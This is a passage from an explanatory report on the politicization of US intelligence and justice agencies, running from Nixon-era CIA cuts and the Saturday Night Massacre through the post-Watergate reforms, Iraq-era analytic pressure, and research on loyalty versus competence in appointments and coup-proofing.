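Schlesinger cut less than Nixon had ordered. About 7 percent of the CIA's staff left within a few months. Published counts range from roughly 1,000 to 1,500 people, most of them from the clandestine service, which ran spies and covert operations. The official reasons were that the agency had too many people as the Vietnam War wound down, that a large group hired in the early 1950s was blocking promotions, and that satellites and other technical methods deserved more of the budget. Schlesinger had reached similar conclusions about cost in a 1971 study for the White House budget office. But he also reportedly told CIA staff that he was there to stop them from undermining Nixon.

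Nixon's motive was therefore largely political, but the evidence suggests Schlesinger chose people more for their age and redundancy than for their views. Few of those who left could have known which reason applied to them. No official is on record as refusing to carry out the cuts, and because the cuts were explained as budget savings, it would have been hard for an official to identify anything improper to refuse.

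Schlesinger was less useful to Nixon than his appointment had suggested. In May 1973 he learned from newspaper reports of the Ellsberg trial that the CIA had equipped Hunt. He then ordered every employee to report any activity that might have broken the law governing the agency. The replies filled almost 700 pages. The *New York Times* exposed some of these activities in December 1974, which led Congress to set up the Church Committee.

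### The Saturday Night Massacre

By then Nixon had tried to remove Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating him. In May 1973 Elliot Richardson, the incoming attorney general, had promised the Senate an independent prosecutor for Watergate and chosen Cox, a Harvard law professor. Richardson issued a regulation that allowed him to dismiss Cox only for "extraordinary improprieties". Cox demanded tapes of Nixon's conversations, and an appeals court backed him. He then refused a compromise in which a senator would have checked White House summaries against the recordings.

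On Saturday, October 20, Nixon ordered Richardson to fire Cox. Richardson resigned instead. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his job. The third in line, Solicitor General Robert Bork, became acting attorney general and dismissed Cox that evening. Bork believed Nixon had the right to give the order. He said he had intended to resign afterward, but that Richardson and Ruckelshaus urged him to stay so the department would still have a leader. FBI agents sealed the prosecutor's offices on White House instructions.

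The two refusals delayed Cox's dismissal by only a few hours, but they showed the public that Nixon's own appointees thought the order was wrong. Protests flooded Congress, and the House began an impeachment inquiry. Within three days Nixon agreed to hand over the tapes Cox had demanded. Cox's staff kept working, and on November 1 the administration named a new prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, and promised not to remove him unless congressional leaders agreed.

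A federal judge ruled later that month that Bork had broken the law by firing Cox while Richardson's regulation was still in force. Bork could have repealed it first. In July 1974 the Supreme Court ordered Nixon to surrender more tapes to Jaworski, including the one from June 23, 1972. Its release in August turned many congressional Republicans against him, and he resigned four days later.

### The reforms

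By 1978 Congress and the Justice Department had adopted five main reforms.

| Reform | Abuse it answered | How it was meant to work | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year term for FBI directors, 1976 | Hoover's 48 years in charge; Gray's eagerness to please Nixon | Limits a director to one term, longer than two presidential terms | Congress, by law |
| Levi guidelines, 1976 | COINTELPRO and open-ended files on dissenters | Agents need evidence of violence and crime before a full domestic security investigation | The attorney general, by order |
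| Intelligence committees, Senate 1976 and House 1977 | Secret programs that few members knew about or questioned | Permanent committees with their own staff review operations and budgets | Each chamber, by vote |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), 1978 | Wiretaps without warrants on officials, reporters and activists | A special court approves national security wiretaps inside the country | Congress, by law |
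| Inspector General Act, 1978 | Fraud and waste in civilian departments | An internal watchdog reports to both the agency's head and Congress | Congress, by law |

FISA put the firmest limits on the agencies. In June 1972, two days after the Watergate arrests, the Supreme Court had ruled that the government needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups in the name of national security, but it left open whether foreign intelligence wiretaps needed one. Under FISA, the attorney general had to approve each application, a senior security official had to certify its purpose, and a judge had to find probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. Officials who wiretapped without legal authority could go to prison. Hoover had stopped the Huston Plan by insisting that a named superior approve each illegal act, and Congress now required similar sign-off from named officials for legal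 wiretaps. The court met in secret and normally heard only from the government, so the process depended heavily on honest applications.

The Levi guidelines, named after Attorney General Edward Levi, set the evidence agents needed to open an investigation. Agents could open a brief preliminary inquiry on thin evidence, but a full investigation required specific facts suggesting that a person or group was or might be using force in violation of federal law. Justice Department lawyers reviewed each full investigation annually. The number of domestic security investigations fell from more than 21,000 in 1973 to a few hundred by late 1976. Much of the fall came before the guidelines took effect, so public exposure and a new director, Clarence Kelley, also contributed.

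Congress considered writing similar limits into a legal charter for the FBI but never passed one, so the attorney general kept control of the rules. Attorney General William French Smith loosened them in 1983. By 2008 the guidelines allowed agents to begin an "assessment" without any factual evidence of wrongdoing, as long as they had an authorized purpose.

Custom filled some of the remaining gaps. In 1978 Attorney General Griffin Bell announced that White House officials should discuss particular cases only with the Justice Department's top leaders, to keep them from pressuring prosecutors directly. Later administrations issued their own versions of this policy. A president could ignore the policy without breaking the law, and it offered little protection if the attorney general was willing to help the White House.

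Each chamber of Congress created its own intelligence committee by resolution, so a president can't abolish the committees, but a majority in either chamber can weaken its own. The committees depend on the agencies for information, and in 1980 Congress required the agencies by law to keep both "fully and currently informed". Helms had no such duty, and he testified that he didn't recall wrestling with whether to tell Congress about the White House's requests.

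Unlike the other reforms, the Inspector General Act did not at first apply to the security agencies. It covered twelve civilian departments and agencies. Congress extended the system to the Defense Department in 1982, the Justice Department in 1988 and the CIA in 1989. Presidents could dismiss an inspector general at any time but had to give Congress their reasons. That requirement was at issue again in the 2025 firings of inspectors general.

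### Why the ten-year term does not stop a firing

The Congressional Research Service notes that the FBI director's ten-year term is only a maximum and that the law places no conditions on removal. Courts had long treated fixed terms this way. In *Parsons v. United States* (1897), the Supreme Court held that a president could remove a federal prosecutor before the end of a four-year term. President Trump could therefore dismiss James Comey in 2017 with more than six years left in Comey's term.

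Two Supreme Court rulings help explain why members of Congress doubted that they could add for-cause protection. In 1926 the Court ruled that Congress could not require the Senate's consent before a president removed an executive official. In 1935 it allowed for-cause protection for members of a regulatory commission, but the FBI's criminal investigations were much closer to the core of the president's job.

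Kent and colleagues also quote a democratic argument from Professor Milton Lowenthal, who testified that law enforcement involves policy choices and value judgments that should, "within limits, be subject to the control of the democratic process". Gray's case adds a practical reason for caution about for-cause protection. If the Senate had confirmed him before his misconduct came out, that protection would have made it harder for Nixon's successor to replace him over doubts that fell short of proof.

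Without for-cause protection, a director's job security depended mainly on new presidents choosing to keep the director they inherited. When Ronald Reagan took office in 1981, he kept William Webster, Jimmy Carter's appointee, but no law required him to.

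## 1977 to 2006: CIA staff cuts and pressure on analysts

President Jimmy Carter put Admiral Stansfield Turner in charge of the CIA in early 1977. Within eight months Turner had begun abolishing 820 jobs in the Directorate of Operations, the agency's clandestine service, which employed about 4,500 people. In 2004 the directorate's two top managers left within two months of the arrival of Porter Goss, a Republican congressman whom President George W. Bush had chosen to run the CIA. Critics called both Turner's job cuts and the 2004 departures purges.

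### Turner's cuts

Turner (1977) gave his reasons for the cuts in *Statement by Admiral Stansfield Turner, Director of Central Intelligence, Concerning Personnel Reductions*, which he sent to the Senate Appropriations Committee that December. He wrote that almost everyone at the CIA thought the directorate had too many people, and that taxpayers should not pay for the excess. The directorate had begun to shrink before he arrived. He asked for a report on its plans and chose the smallest cut in it. He made the cut over two years instead of relying on retirements over six, because he thought the longer uncertainty would be worse for morale. Attrition was still to account for 649 of the 820 posts, according to Naval Intelligence Professionals' obituary, *Taps ADM Stansfield Turner, USN Ret* (2018).

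The dismissal notices did the most damage to Turner's reputation. Time's *Shaping Tomorrow's CIA* reported that 212 employees received a photocopied memo announcing their dismissal on October 31, 1977. The press called it the Halloween massacre. The directorate had scored most staff on their fitness reports and their rankings by its regular evaluation boards, using a formula it published in early October, before anyone received a notice. A panel of senior officers ranked staff in the top grades. Turner wrote that exceptions to the rankings were rare and that he had found no bias over "agreement with current management". He denied press reports that the vice president or a White House aide had ordered the cuts.

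Turner's motives may have been more mixed. A former aide told Time that he was "deeply suspicious of the clandestine services" and disliked their fine clothes and accents. Turner also justified the cuts by saying that satellites and other technology had reduced the need for field agents, which many officers disputed (Time's *Spooked Spooks at the CIA*). According to a source in *CIA Begins a Purge of 'Spy' Division*, many of those dismissed had ratings in the top 5 percent, although employees had expected the bottom 5 percent to be cut. Turner conceded that he was losing some very capable people and said most of the weaker ones had already gone.

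Still, this looks like a harsh reorganization rather than a loyalty purge. The Washington Post's *'Dear John' Letters at the CIA* (1977) reported that even some of the station chiefs Turner fired admitted the directorate was overstaffed. The budget reason alone proves little, since Nixon had told his officials in 1972 to use the same reason as a cover. The stronger evidence is that the directorate's own staff had proposed cuts of this size or larger, and that a published formula mostly determined who left. Turner's critics complained that he distrusted spies in general, not that he spared Carter's supporters.

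### Goss's CIA

Goss had been a CIA officer before he entered Congress, where he chaired the House Intelligence Committee. At his confirmation hearing in September 2004, he promised "a nonpartisan approach to the job", according to The Nation's *Destabilizing the CIA*. Several aides he brought from the committee soon clashed with the agency's managers. On November 15, Stephen Kappes, who ran the clandestine service, resigned along with his deputy, Michael Sulick. By most accounts, Goss's chief of staff had told Kappes to get rid of Sulick after an argument, and Kappes had refused. The CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, had announced his retirement a few days earlier. Jami Miscik, the head of analysis, left early in 2005 after Goss decided to replace her.

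On the day Kappes resigned, Goss emailed all staff a memo. "We support the administration and its policies in our work," he wrote, and employees should not "identify with, support or champion opposition" to them. In the next sentence, which his critics quoted less often, he told staff to provide the intelligence "as we see it" (Dawn's *CIA officials told not to oppose govt* (2004)). A CIA spokesperson said Goss meant intelligence support for policymakers, not partisan support (the Mail & Guardian's *CIA memo urges spies to support Bush* (2004)).

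Goss said he was shaking up the agency because Bush had asked him to fix the failures over September 11 and Iraq's weapons (The Washington Times, 2004). Those failures were real, but they do not readily explain the loss of Kappes, who had recently helped persuade Libya to give up its weapons programs. Newsday had reported another reason, that the White House had ordered a purge of Bush's critics at the CIA (Democracy Now!'s *Goss Tells CIA Employees* (2004)). Leaks from the agency had embarrassed Bush during that year's election campaign.

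The replacements are mixed evidence of politicization. Kappes's job went to Jose Rodriguez, a career officer who had run the CIA's Counterterrorism Center. The agency's third-ranking post went to Kyle Foggo, a mid-level logistics officer who later pleaded guilty to fraud. More senior officers left over the next year, but it is hard to tell how many Goss forced out. Paul Pillar, a senior CIA analyst who retired in 2005, thought the press had exaggerated stories of forced departures, because people close to retirement often need only a small push to leave. His 2006 remarks are transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq*.

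Goss's tenure resembles a loyalty purge more than Turner's cuts do, but the evidence does not establish that it was one. Goss resigned in May 2006, and his successor, General Michael Hayden, brought Kappes back as deputy director. Bush was still president, which suggests that Kappes's quarrel had been with Goss's aides more than with the White House.

### Direct and indirect politicization

A president who wants particular findings can pressure analysts instead of removing them. In *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (2008), the political scientist Joshua Rovner defines politicization as manipulating intelligence to reflect policy preferences. In direct politicization, leaders intervene to change specific conclusions, and they reward analysts who comply or threaten those who don't. In indirect politicization, leaders tacitly signal the answer they want.

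In 1963, CIA director John McCone directly pressured analysts by sending back a pessimistic draft estimate on the war in Vietnam and telling them to heed officials who were more hopeful. They revised it, but the first draft proved right, and McCone apologized. Pillar, in *The Perils of Politicization*, attributes the episode partly to McCone's weak position at the White House, since the agencies had wrongly predicted that the Soviet Union would not put missiles in Cuba. Later in the war, military commanders pressed analysts to lower their count of enemy troops. The two sides settled on an estimate that left certain militias out of the total and mentioned them in footnotes and back pages.

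Some officials have targeted the analysts themselves. In 2005 senators heard accusations that John Bolton, while at the State Department, had tried to transfer or remove analysts who would not change their findings on Cuba and Syria. *Analysts and Policymakers* (Wald, 2006) notes that witnesses gave very different accounts of what happened. Similar concerns arose in 2025, when the Director of National Intelligence removed the leaders of the National Intelligence Council.

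Pillar thinks that direct pressure is uncommon and often fails, because analysts recognize it as improper and resist. Indirect pressure is harder to resist. Analysts learn what leaders want from speeches and meetings, and most of their questions have no certain answer, so a slight preference can tip a judgment. Pillar describes several ways this happens:

- Managers ask harder questions about drafts that will annoy policymakers, and send them back more often.
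- Analysts keep a judgment but move it, or its caveats, to a less prominent place.
- Policymakers keep asking about one hypothesis, and the volume of answers makes it look more plausible than it is.

Analysts may not notice that they are making these adjustments. Pillar concedes that outsiders can rarely prove it happened in a given case, since nobody knows what the same analysts would have written for a different president.

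### The Gates hearings

The Senate faced this problem of proof in 1991, when President George H. W. Bush nominated Robert Gates to run the CIA. Gates had headed the agency's analysts from 1982 to 1986 under William Casey, who had strong views on the Soviet Union. Several former analysts accused Gates of slanting their work to please Casey and the Reagan administration. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Nomination of Robert M. Gates to Be Director of Central Intelligence* (1991) describes interviews with about 80 analysts. Six testified in public, three on each side.

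Jennifer Glaudemans, who had worked in the office of Soviet analysis, compared politicization to fog. She said that the pressure left almost no paper trail, but that analysts knew what senior managers wanted and censored themselves. Wayne Limberg, a former branch chief there, wrote in a sworn statement that more than once he had to talk analysts into writing a paper because they were convinced that "Gates will never let it out".

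Gates's defenders replied that he was a demanding editor. Graham Fuller, who had overseen estimates on the Middle East, testified that nobody had ever told him what to conclude. He also thought that the Soviet office took too benign a view of Moscow's aims in the Third World, and that Gates had good reason to challenge it. Richard Kerr, the CIA's acting director, said that a charge of politicization needed evidence of deliberate efforts to change conclusions. Douglas MacEachin, who had run the Soviet office, said the charge could be unfair to a manager because investigators can't disprove it and can only report that they found no evidence.

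Much of the argument was about a 1985 paper on whether the Soviet Union had been behind the 1981 shooting of Pope John Paul II. Melvin Goodman, a former senior Soviet analyst, testified that Gates had ordered a one-sided study, rewritten its main judgments, removed a note warning that it was one-sided, and attached a misleading cover memo. Goodman had not worked on the paper, and the people who had contradicted him under oath. Its principal author, Elizabeth Seeger, said Gates called himself "agnostic" and had refused to retitle it to suggest a stronger link to the Kremlin. Another official, Lance Haus, said he had written the cover memo himself and that he and his colleagues had dropped the note.

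The evidence for direct politicization was weak in this case, but there was some support for indirect politicization. Gates had ordered an internal review of the CIA's work on the shooting. The reviewers found nobody at the working level who agreed with the paper's overall argument except its two main authors. They concluded that a belief that senior managers were biased might have skewed the judgments, whether or not those managers had directed them. Gates admitted that the cover memo should have mentioned other explanations.

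The committee voted 11 to 4 to endorse him, and the Senate confirmed him. He promised to have the CIA's inspector general watch for such problems.

### Iraq and the Office of Special Plans

After the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, US forces failed to find the chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs that the agencies had described. Two official inquiries asked whether the Bush administration had pressured the analysts. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded unanimously in July 2004 that it had not, according to War and Decision, the website of Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's policy chief at the time. In March 2005 a presidential commission led by former senator Charles Robb and Judge Laurence Silberman found that the agencies had not changed "any analytic judgments in response to political pressure" (OnTheIssues). But the commission also found it hard to deny that analysts worked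 in an environment that discouraged skepticism (The Nation, *WMD Commission Stonewalls*). Bush had not authorized the commission to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence (Media Matters, 2006).

Pillar had overseen intelligence on the Middle East before and during the war. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that both inquiries had in effect asked analysts whether anyone had twisted their arms, and that the answer was bound to be no. The Robb-Silberman commission had noticed that drafts passed review more easily if they suited the administration, but Pillar complained that it never asked why. He thought managers wanted to avoid the unpleasantness of giving policymakers papers they would not like.

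Senator Pat Roberts, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee, answered that it had interviewed more than 250 analysts, including Pillar, and that none had reported any pressure (Washington Examiner's *(Update) “Politicized” Intelligence and the CIA* (2006)). A commentary in The Christian Science Monitor's *Politicizing intelligence?* argued that, on Pillar's own evidence, the intelligence agencies had politicized themselves. This is a fair reply to an accusation of direct pressure, but a weak one to Pillar's actual claim that managers had anticipated their superiors' reactions.

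The commission's own interviews give Pillar some support. Wald, who served on it, describes Energy Department officials who doubted the main evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. But they "went along" with the majority's conclusion because the department didn't want to contradict it just before a war. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) pointed to CIA analysts who had to leave the agency's weapons center after pressing for a reassessment of its claims about Iraq. The commission treated this as bad management. Carnegie thought the managers were protecting a finding that the White House relied on. That is plausible, but the episode doesn't show that anyone at the White House asked them to.

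Pillar did not think political pressure explained the main error. He said that without it, the estimates on weapons would have had different wording and emphasis but much the same conclusions. He was much harsher about the claim that Iraq was allied with al-Qaeda, which he called "a manufactured issue". The intelligence agencies never judged the relationship to be close to an alliance.

On that question, Pentagon officials bypassed the intelligence agencies. The Office of Special Plans, which Feith and Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz set up in September 2002, gave senior officials intelligence on Iraq that analysts had not vetted. People often use its name for all the intelligence work in Feith's office, but a small separate team searched for links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. In August 2002, members of that team told Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld that the CIA consistently underestimated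 those links. One of them had written that readers of a CIA paper should ignore the agency's interpretation. The next month, Feith's office briefed advisers to the vice president and the national security adviser, two days before the CIA finished its own assessment.

The Pentagon's inspector general concluded in 2007 that this work was inappropriate but not illegal. Feith replied that his staff had been criticizing the agencies' consensus, so they naturally disagreed with it. Officials are entitled to challenge analysts, and the agencies' errors on Iraqi weapons show why they should. But Feith's office was giving policymakers what amounted to a rival intelligence assessment, and the staff who wrote it reported to an official who was helping to make the policy.

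Feith's office also put pressure on the agencies by repeatedly asking about contacts between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Hayden, who ran the NSA at the time, later told the Senate that after many such inquiries he added a disclaimer to the NSA's reports on the subject. He said that if someone told him to look only for the bad things his three children had done, he could put together a pretty damning file on them.

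### When leaders press the agencies

Presidents can ignore intelligence they dislike, but they sometimes risk a scandal by trying to change it. Rovner argues that they do this when they have committed themselves to a controversial policy and need help selling it. The public assumes that intelligence agencies have secret evidence, so the agencies' support is more persuasive than a speech. A hedged estimate does little to help sell a policy, so leaders push for certainty as well as for a particular answer.

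Rovner tested the idea on three pairs of cases. The first was President Lyndon Johnson's treatment of intelligence on Vietnam, which he at first ignored before later pressuring the agencies over it. The second was the Nixon and Ford administrations, which both politicized estimates of the Soviet strategic threat despite their differences. The third was the American and British governments before the Iraq war. Rovner found that domestic politics explained the pattern better than the agencies' organization or the personalities involved. In *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, an SMU interview about his later book, he also rejects the official inquiries into Iraq and says pressure from the Bush administration contributed to the flawed intelligence.

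Six cases are too few to settle the matter, but Iraq fits the pattern well. Members of Congress asked for an intelligence estimate shortly before they voted on the war, and supporters could cite it to justify their votes. When Secretary of State Colin Powell made the case for war at the United Nations, CIA director George Tenet sat behind him on camera. Pillar likewise thinks politicization is worst when leaders find it hardest to win support.

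If Rovner is right, a president has less reason to pressure analysts about a secret program, because the president does not need public support for it and can ignore their warnings.

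## 1999 onward: What research finds about choosing loyal officials over able ones

A president who intends to ignore an agency's warnings still has to appoint someone to run it. The ablest candidates are often not the most loyal, a problem researchers call the loyalty-competence trade-off. They have studied it mostly in dictatorships, where a disloyal deputy can get the ruler killed. In the United States, researchers have asked the milder question of whether government programs run worse under political appointees than under career managers.

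### Dictators and their viziers

"Dictators and Their Viziers", by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, presents what the political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. Viziers were the chief ministers of Muslim monarchs. In a 2013 Moscow Times article, *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, one of the two economists called it a "toy model", useful for a rough idea of how things work but often impractical for precise estimates.

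Egorov and Sonin's *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2023) sets out a later version. A ruler faces a challenger but doesn't know whether he is vulnerable. He can pay for a strong defense or save the money, and he falls only if he is vulnerable and undefended. He appoints a deputy to find out, chooses how able that deputy is, and follows the deputy's advice.

An able deputy raises fewer false alarms, so the ruler wastes less on defense. But an able deputy also knows when a lie would bring the ruler down, and may have friends in the opposition who would pay for it. Weak deputies stay loyal because they can't tell real alarms from false ones, which makes them too unsure to risk betrayal. If they say all is well after a false alarm, the ruler survives, discovers the lie and punishes them.

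Suppose the ruler is vulnerable with probability q. The deputy always gets an alarm when he is, and correctly sees that he is safe with probability θ, which measures ability. After an alarm, the probability that the danger is real is

p = q / [q + (1 − q)(1 − θ)]

The deputy earns a wage w for honest advice. A deputy who lies gets a reward R from the challenger if the danger is real and a punishment π if it isn't. If p is the probability that the danger is real, the deputy lies when pR − (1 − p)π is greater than w.

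In an invented example of how much ability matters, q is 0.2, the wage is 1 and the punishment is 5. A perfectly informed deputy will lie for any reward above 1. A deputy with ability θ of 0.5 needs more than 13, and one with no ability needs more than 25.

This also explains why weak rulers pick weaker deputies. If q rises to 0.5, the half-able deputy will lie for any reward above 4, rather than above 13, because an alarm is more likely to be real. The ruler also gains less from an able deputy, since he would need the defense half the time anyway.

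### A worked example

A simpler example, also with invented numbers, shows the trade-off between two candidates. Candidate A adds 10 units of value and betrays the leader with probability 0.20. Candidate B adds 6 units and betrays with probability 0.02. If the leader loses L units from a betrayal, A is worth 10 − 0.20L and B is worth 6 − 0.02L. These are equal when 0.18L = 4, so the leader prefers B once L exceeds about 22.

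| Cost of betrayal (L) | Value of A to the leader | Value of B to the leader | Leader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.0 | 5.8 | A |
| 22.2 | 5.6 | 5.6 | Either |
| 50 | 0.0 | 5.0 | B |
| 100 | −10.0 | 4.0 | B |

The leader who switches to B is acting sensibly, but the agency loses 4 units of useful work. The switching point also depends on how much ability is worth. If a war raised A's contribution to 20 units and left B's at 6, the leader would keep A until L reached about 78. If B's contribution rose to 9, for example because AI could do much of an able deputy's work, the leader would switch when L reached about 6.

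In Egorov and Sonin's 2023 model, a ruler who represses the opposition faces fewer challenges but can expect harsher treatment if he falls, because the new ruler will see him as a dangerous enemy. He therefore puts more weight on loyalty, appoints less able advisers and makes worse decisions. Egorov and Sonin offer this as an explanation for Vladimir Putin's decision to invade Ukraine in 2022.

The paper is theoretical and does not test that case. It cites four studies from 2015 to 2022 as empirical confirmation of the basic trade-off. It also mentions an exception, the Spanish dictator Francisco Franco, who brought in competent economic reformers in the late 1950s after two decades in power.

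### Coup-proofing

A ruler also has to worry about the army, which can overthrow him without any help from his deputy. Coup-proofing means arranging the armed forces so that they can't. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, studied how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria did it. Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad led the last of them and was still in power when Quinlivan wrote. Quinlivan found five common elements:

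- The ruler fills the posts that matter most in a coup with people from his own family, tribe or sect.
- A second army, separate from the regular one, protects the regime.
- Several security agencies watch the army and each other, and each reports to the ruler separately.
- Regular officers get good technical training.
- The government spends heavily to keep all these groups content.

The training seems to conflict with the viziers model, which suggests that a ruler should fear able officers. Quinlivan argues that professional training makes officers more aware of how a coup could fail. Trained officers conclude that they would need many units to defeat the second army. That requires more conspirators and detailed plans, which make the security agencies more likely to catch them. An officer's skill at fighting is therefore less dangerous to a ruler than knowledge of the ruler's political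 weaknesses.

In 1973 Nazim Kzar, the security chief of Iraq's ruling party, nearly overthrew the government. Quinlivan thinks he got so close largely because he ran the regime's only security service. In response, the government created more security services. This protected it from any one powerful security chief, much as rivals might have limited Hoover, but it also left the ruler as the only person with complete information.

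Coup-proofing made the armies worse at fighting wars. Before the 1973 war with Israel, Egypt and Syria each received several hundred new Soviet tanks. Egypt gave them to the brigades that led its attack across the Suez Canal, while Syria kept them out of its frontline divisions and gave some to Asad's Republican Guards. The Guards seem to have lost many of theirs in a single attack on the third day. Iraq's army chief of staff said that the country's Republican Guard invaded Kuwait in 1990 without telling him.

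In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), Talmadge compared North with South Vietnam and Iran with Iraq on how their militaries handled promotion, training, command and information. She found that regimes facing serious coup threats tended to adopt practices that wasted their military power. The same ruler could also change these practices. Iraq fought much better late in its war with Iran, and in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, Talmadge (2013) attributes this to Saddam Hussein's changed view of the threats he faced, which led him to alter how he promoted, trained and commanded his officers. In terms of the worked example, the war had made ability worth more to him.

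Coup-proofing may not make rulers as safe as they hope. *The Myth of Coup-proofing* uses data on coups in the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013. The number of coups fell over the period, and sophisticated coup-proofing gave rulers more time, but the underlying risk of a coup stayed high.

### Whom dictators purge

The most detailed evidence on a military purge comes from Stalin's Red Army. Zakharov and Sonin (2025), in *The Anatomy of the Great Terror*, collected biographies of about 1,850 officers who held the rank of general or its equivalent in 1936. More than half were arrested or worse in 1937 and 1938, and the government executed at least 780, including three of the country's five highest-ranked officers.

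Among officers of the same rank, the younger ones were more likely to be victims. Zakharov and Sonin treat youth as a sign of ability, because an officer who reaches a high rank early has probably earned it. Ethnic minorities, officers with foreign contacts and those who had held high rank in the tsar's army were also at greater risk. In 1941 and 1942, after Germany invaded, the army instead promoted younger officers more often. Zakharov and Sonin conclude that Stalin had removed the kind of officer he later needed.

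They call that last result correlational, and the evidence on ability is also indirect. Young generals may have worried Stalin because they were ambitious or popular, whether or not they were good commanders. He may also have considered ability together with ambition and popularity, since talent makes a rival more dangerous.

The study also tested whether Stalin was responding to a real conspiracy. If he had been, arrests should have spread from plotters to the people who worked with them. But many former subordinates of Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, the most famous victim, survived, and an officer's arrest was only weakly related to the arrest of a superior or subordinate. Zakharov and Sonin infer that Stalin was removing potential rivals in advance. The survival of subordinates therefore doesn't rule out a purge, since a leader who fears a few able people may leave their staff alone.

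Zakharov and Sonin also summarize purge research on other countries:

| Study | What the researchers examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Sudduth (2017) | 111 countries, 1969–2003 | Military purges in 10 percent of country-years, more often after coups, when rivals were weak |
| Lorentzen and Lu (2018) | China's campaign against provincial leaders, 2012–15 | It hit officials who had probably gained promotion by illicit means, but some factional ties gave protection |
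| Goldring and Matthews (2021) | 572 members of elites in 16 purges | First-generation elites were at greater risk than later ones, who owed their positions to the dictator |

Sudduth's finding adds a risk that the viziers model leaves out, which is that the targets of a purge can strike first. A frightened ruler therefore has the strongest motive for a purge but may not dare to start one. Attempted purges provoked successful coups in Uganda in 1971 and Pakistan in 1999. The Chinese case shows that a purge can be hard to distinguish from honest law enforcement, since the same campaign can punish real corruption and spare the leader's friends.

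### Why secure jobs produce experts

The research on dictators takes an official's ability as given. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, ask why officials in a democracy would bother to become experts. Much of what a good official knows, such as an agency's records system or the details of one policy, has little value in any other job. Learning it takes years, and the effort is wasted if the official soon loses the job or has to use the knowledge for policies they dislike.

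Gailmard and Patty's model has a legislature and an official, and it lasts two periods. The legislature decides how much freedom the official has to set policy. The official decides whether to invest in expertise, which reveals how a policy will turn out, and later whether to stay. Some officials, called zealots, care about policy. The rest, called slackers, care only about pay and conditions.

Job security makes investing in expertise less risky. Suppose, in another invented example, that becoming an expert takes a zealot 4 units of effort and brings 3 units of satisfaction in each of two periods on the job. The effort is worthwhile only if the chance of keeping the job for the second period is above one in three. But security alone is not enough, because the benefit of expertise comes from the freedom to shape policy. Only zealots value that freedom, so slackers never become experts, however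 safe their jobs are.

The model therefore has two kinds of outcome. In one, nobody invests in expertise or stays long, and the government might as well hand out jobs to its supporters. In the other, zealots become experts and make careers in government, but they shift policy toward their own views. Gailmard and Patty conclude that the traditional ideal of a neutral expert who faithfully carries out any elected leader's policy doesn't fit the incentives.

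This is a serious argument for protecting career officials, but it also gives presidents a legitimate reason to distrust them. Hoover is an extreme example of an official whom presidents had reason to distrust. The model also helps explain why the threat of a purge could do damage before anyone loses a job. Officials who expect the next administration to remove them have less reason to learn things that only their agency can use.

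### Appointees and career managers in the United States

The best-known measurements of US managers use program scores from President George W. Bush's budget office. Its examiners and the agencies jointly answered 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions about each federal program's purpose, planning, management and results, and converted the answers to a score from 0 to 100. Lewis (2007), in *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, matched the scores of 614 programs to the officials who ran the bureaus responsible for them. The title refers to the Pendleton Act of 1883, which began replacing patronage with hiring on merit.

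| Type of bureau chief | Average program score | Had worked in the bureau before | Average time in the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career manager | 69.6 | 71% | 38 months |
| Senate-confirmed appointee | 63.5 | 25% | 20 months |
| Appointee in the senior executive service | 58.7 | 37% | 17 months |

Appointees often ran larger bureaus with more expensive programs, so the raw gap could reflect harder jobs. After Lewis controlled for program type, program size and other differences, programs under appointees still scored 5 to 6 points lower. He estimated that this difference was roughly equivalent to moving from the 5th percentile to the 10th. Previous experience in the bureau and longer tenure were associated with better scores. Appointees had more education and more private-sector experience, but neither was related to performance.

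Lewis also found that programs under chiefs with fixed terms scored 11 to 12 points higher than others. This difference is larger than the gap between appointees and career managers, although only about 7 percent of the programs had such chiefs. The finding suggests that some protection from the president can help an agency, but it doesn't show that the fixed term caused the higher score.

Politics may have affected the scores, since programs created under Democratic presidents scored about 3.5 points lower. Lewis argues that a White House bias would probably have favored its own appointees, which would make the true gap between them and career managers larger. But the gap was not robust when he replaced the numerical scores with the budget office's broad grades, such as "adequate" or "effective". With full controls, he could not rule out that the two groups did equally well.

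An appointee is also not necessarily a loyalist. Gallo and Lewis (2012), in *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance*, came closer to measuring loyalty by separating appointees who had worked for the president's campaign or party from other appointees. Among the 1,016 programs they compared, those under campaign and party appointees scored lower than those under other appointees or career managers, according to the abstract in The Monkey Cage's *Presidential patronage makes for bad managers* (2013). This fits the trade-off, though campaign or party work is only a rough measure of loyalty.

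### The case for appointees

Management scores leave out much of what voters want from an agency. A career manager could run a program efficiently while resisting a policy the president campaigned and won on. Lewis describes a long line of research arguing that appointees bring energy and responsiveness, understand elected leaders' wishes better, and are less likely to see everything from their bureau's point of view. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued during Bush's presidency that appointees do political work most career executives would not enjoy. Gallo and Lewis themselves accept that campaign and party appointments arguably improve accountability.

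All of this is consistent with Lewis's result, because an agency can become more responsive and less well managed at the same time. But it means democratic control might be worth a five-point loss. A mixture of the two kinds of official may work best. Lewis cites a study he wrote with George Krause and James Douglas in which the most accurate state economic forecasts came from agencies where either an appointed director led career staff or a career director led staff whom their superiors could dismiss at will.

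The accountability argument is weaker for security agencies because voters usually can't see what the NSA collects or whom the FBI is investigating. When a new appointee changes a school program, voters can see the change and punish the president if they dislike the result. An appointee at a security agency may do what the president asks without the public ever learning what the request was.

### What transfers poorly from dictatorships

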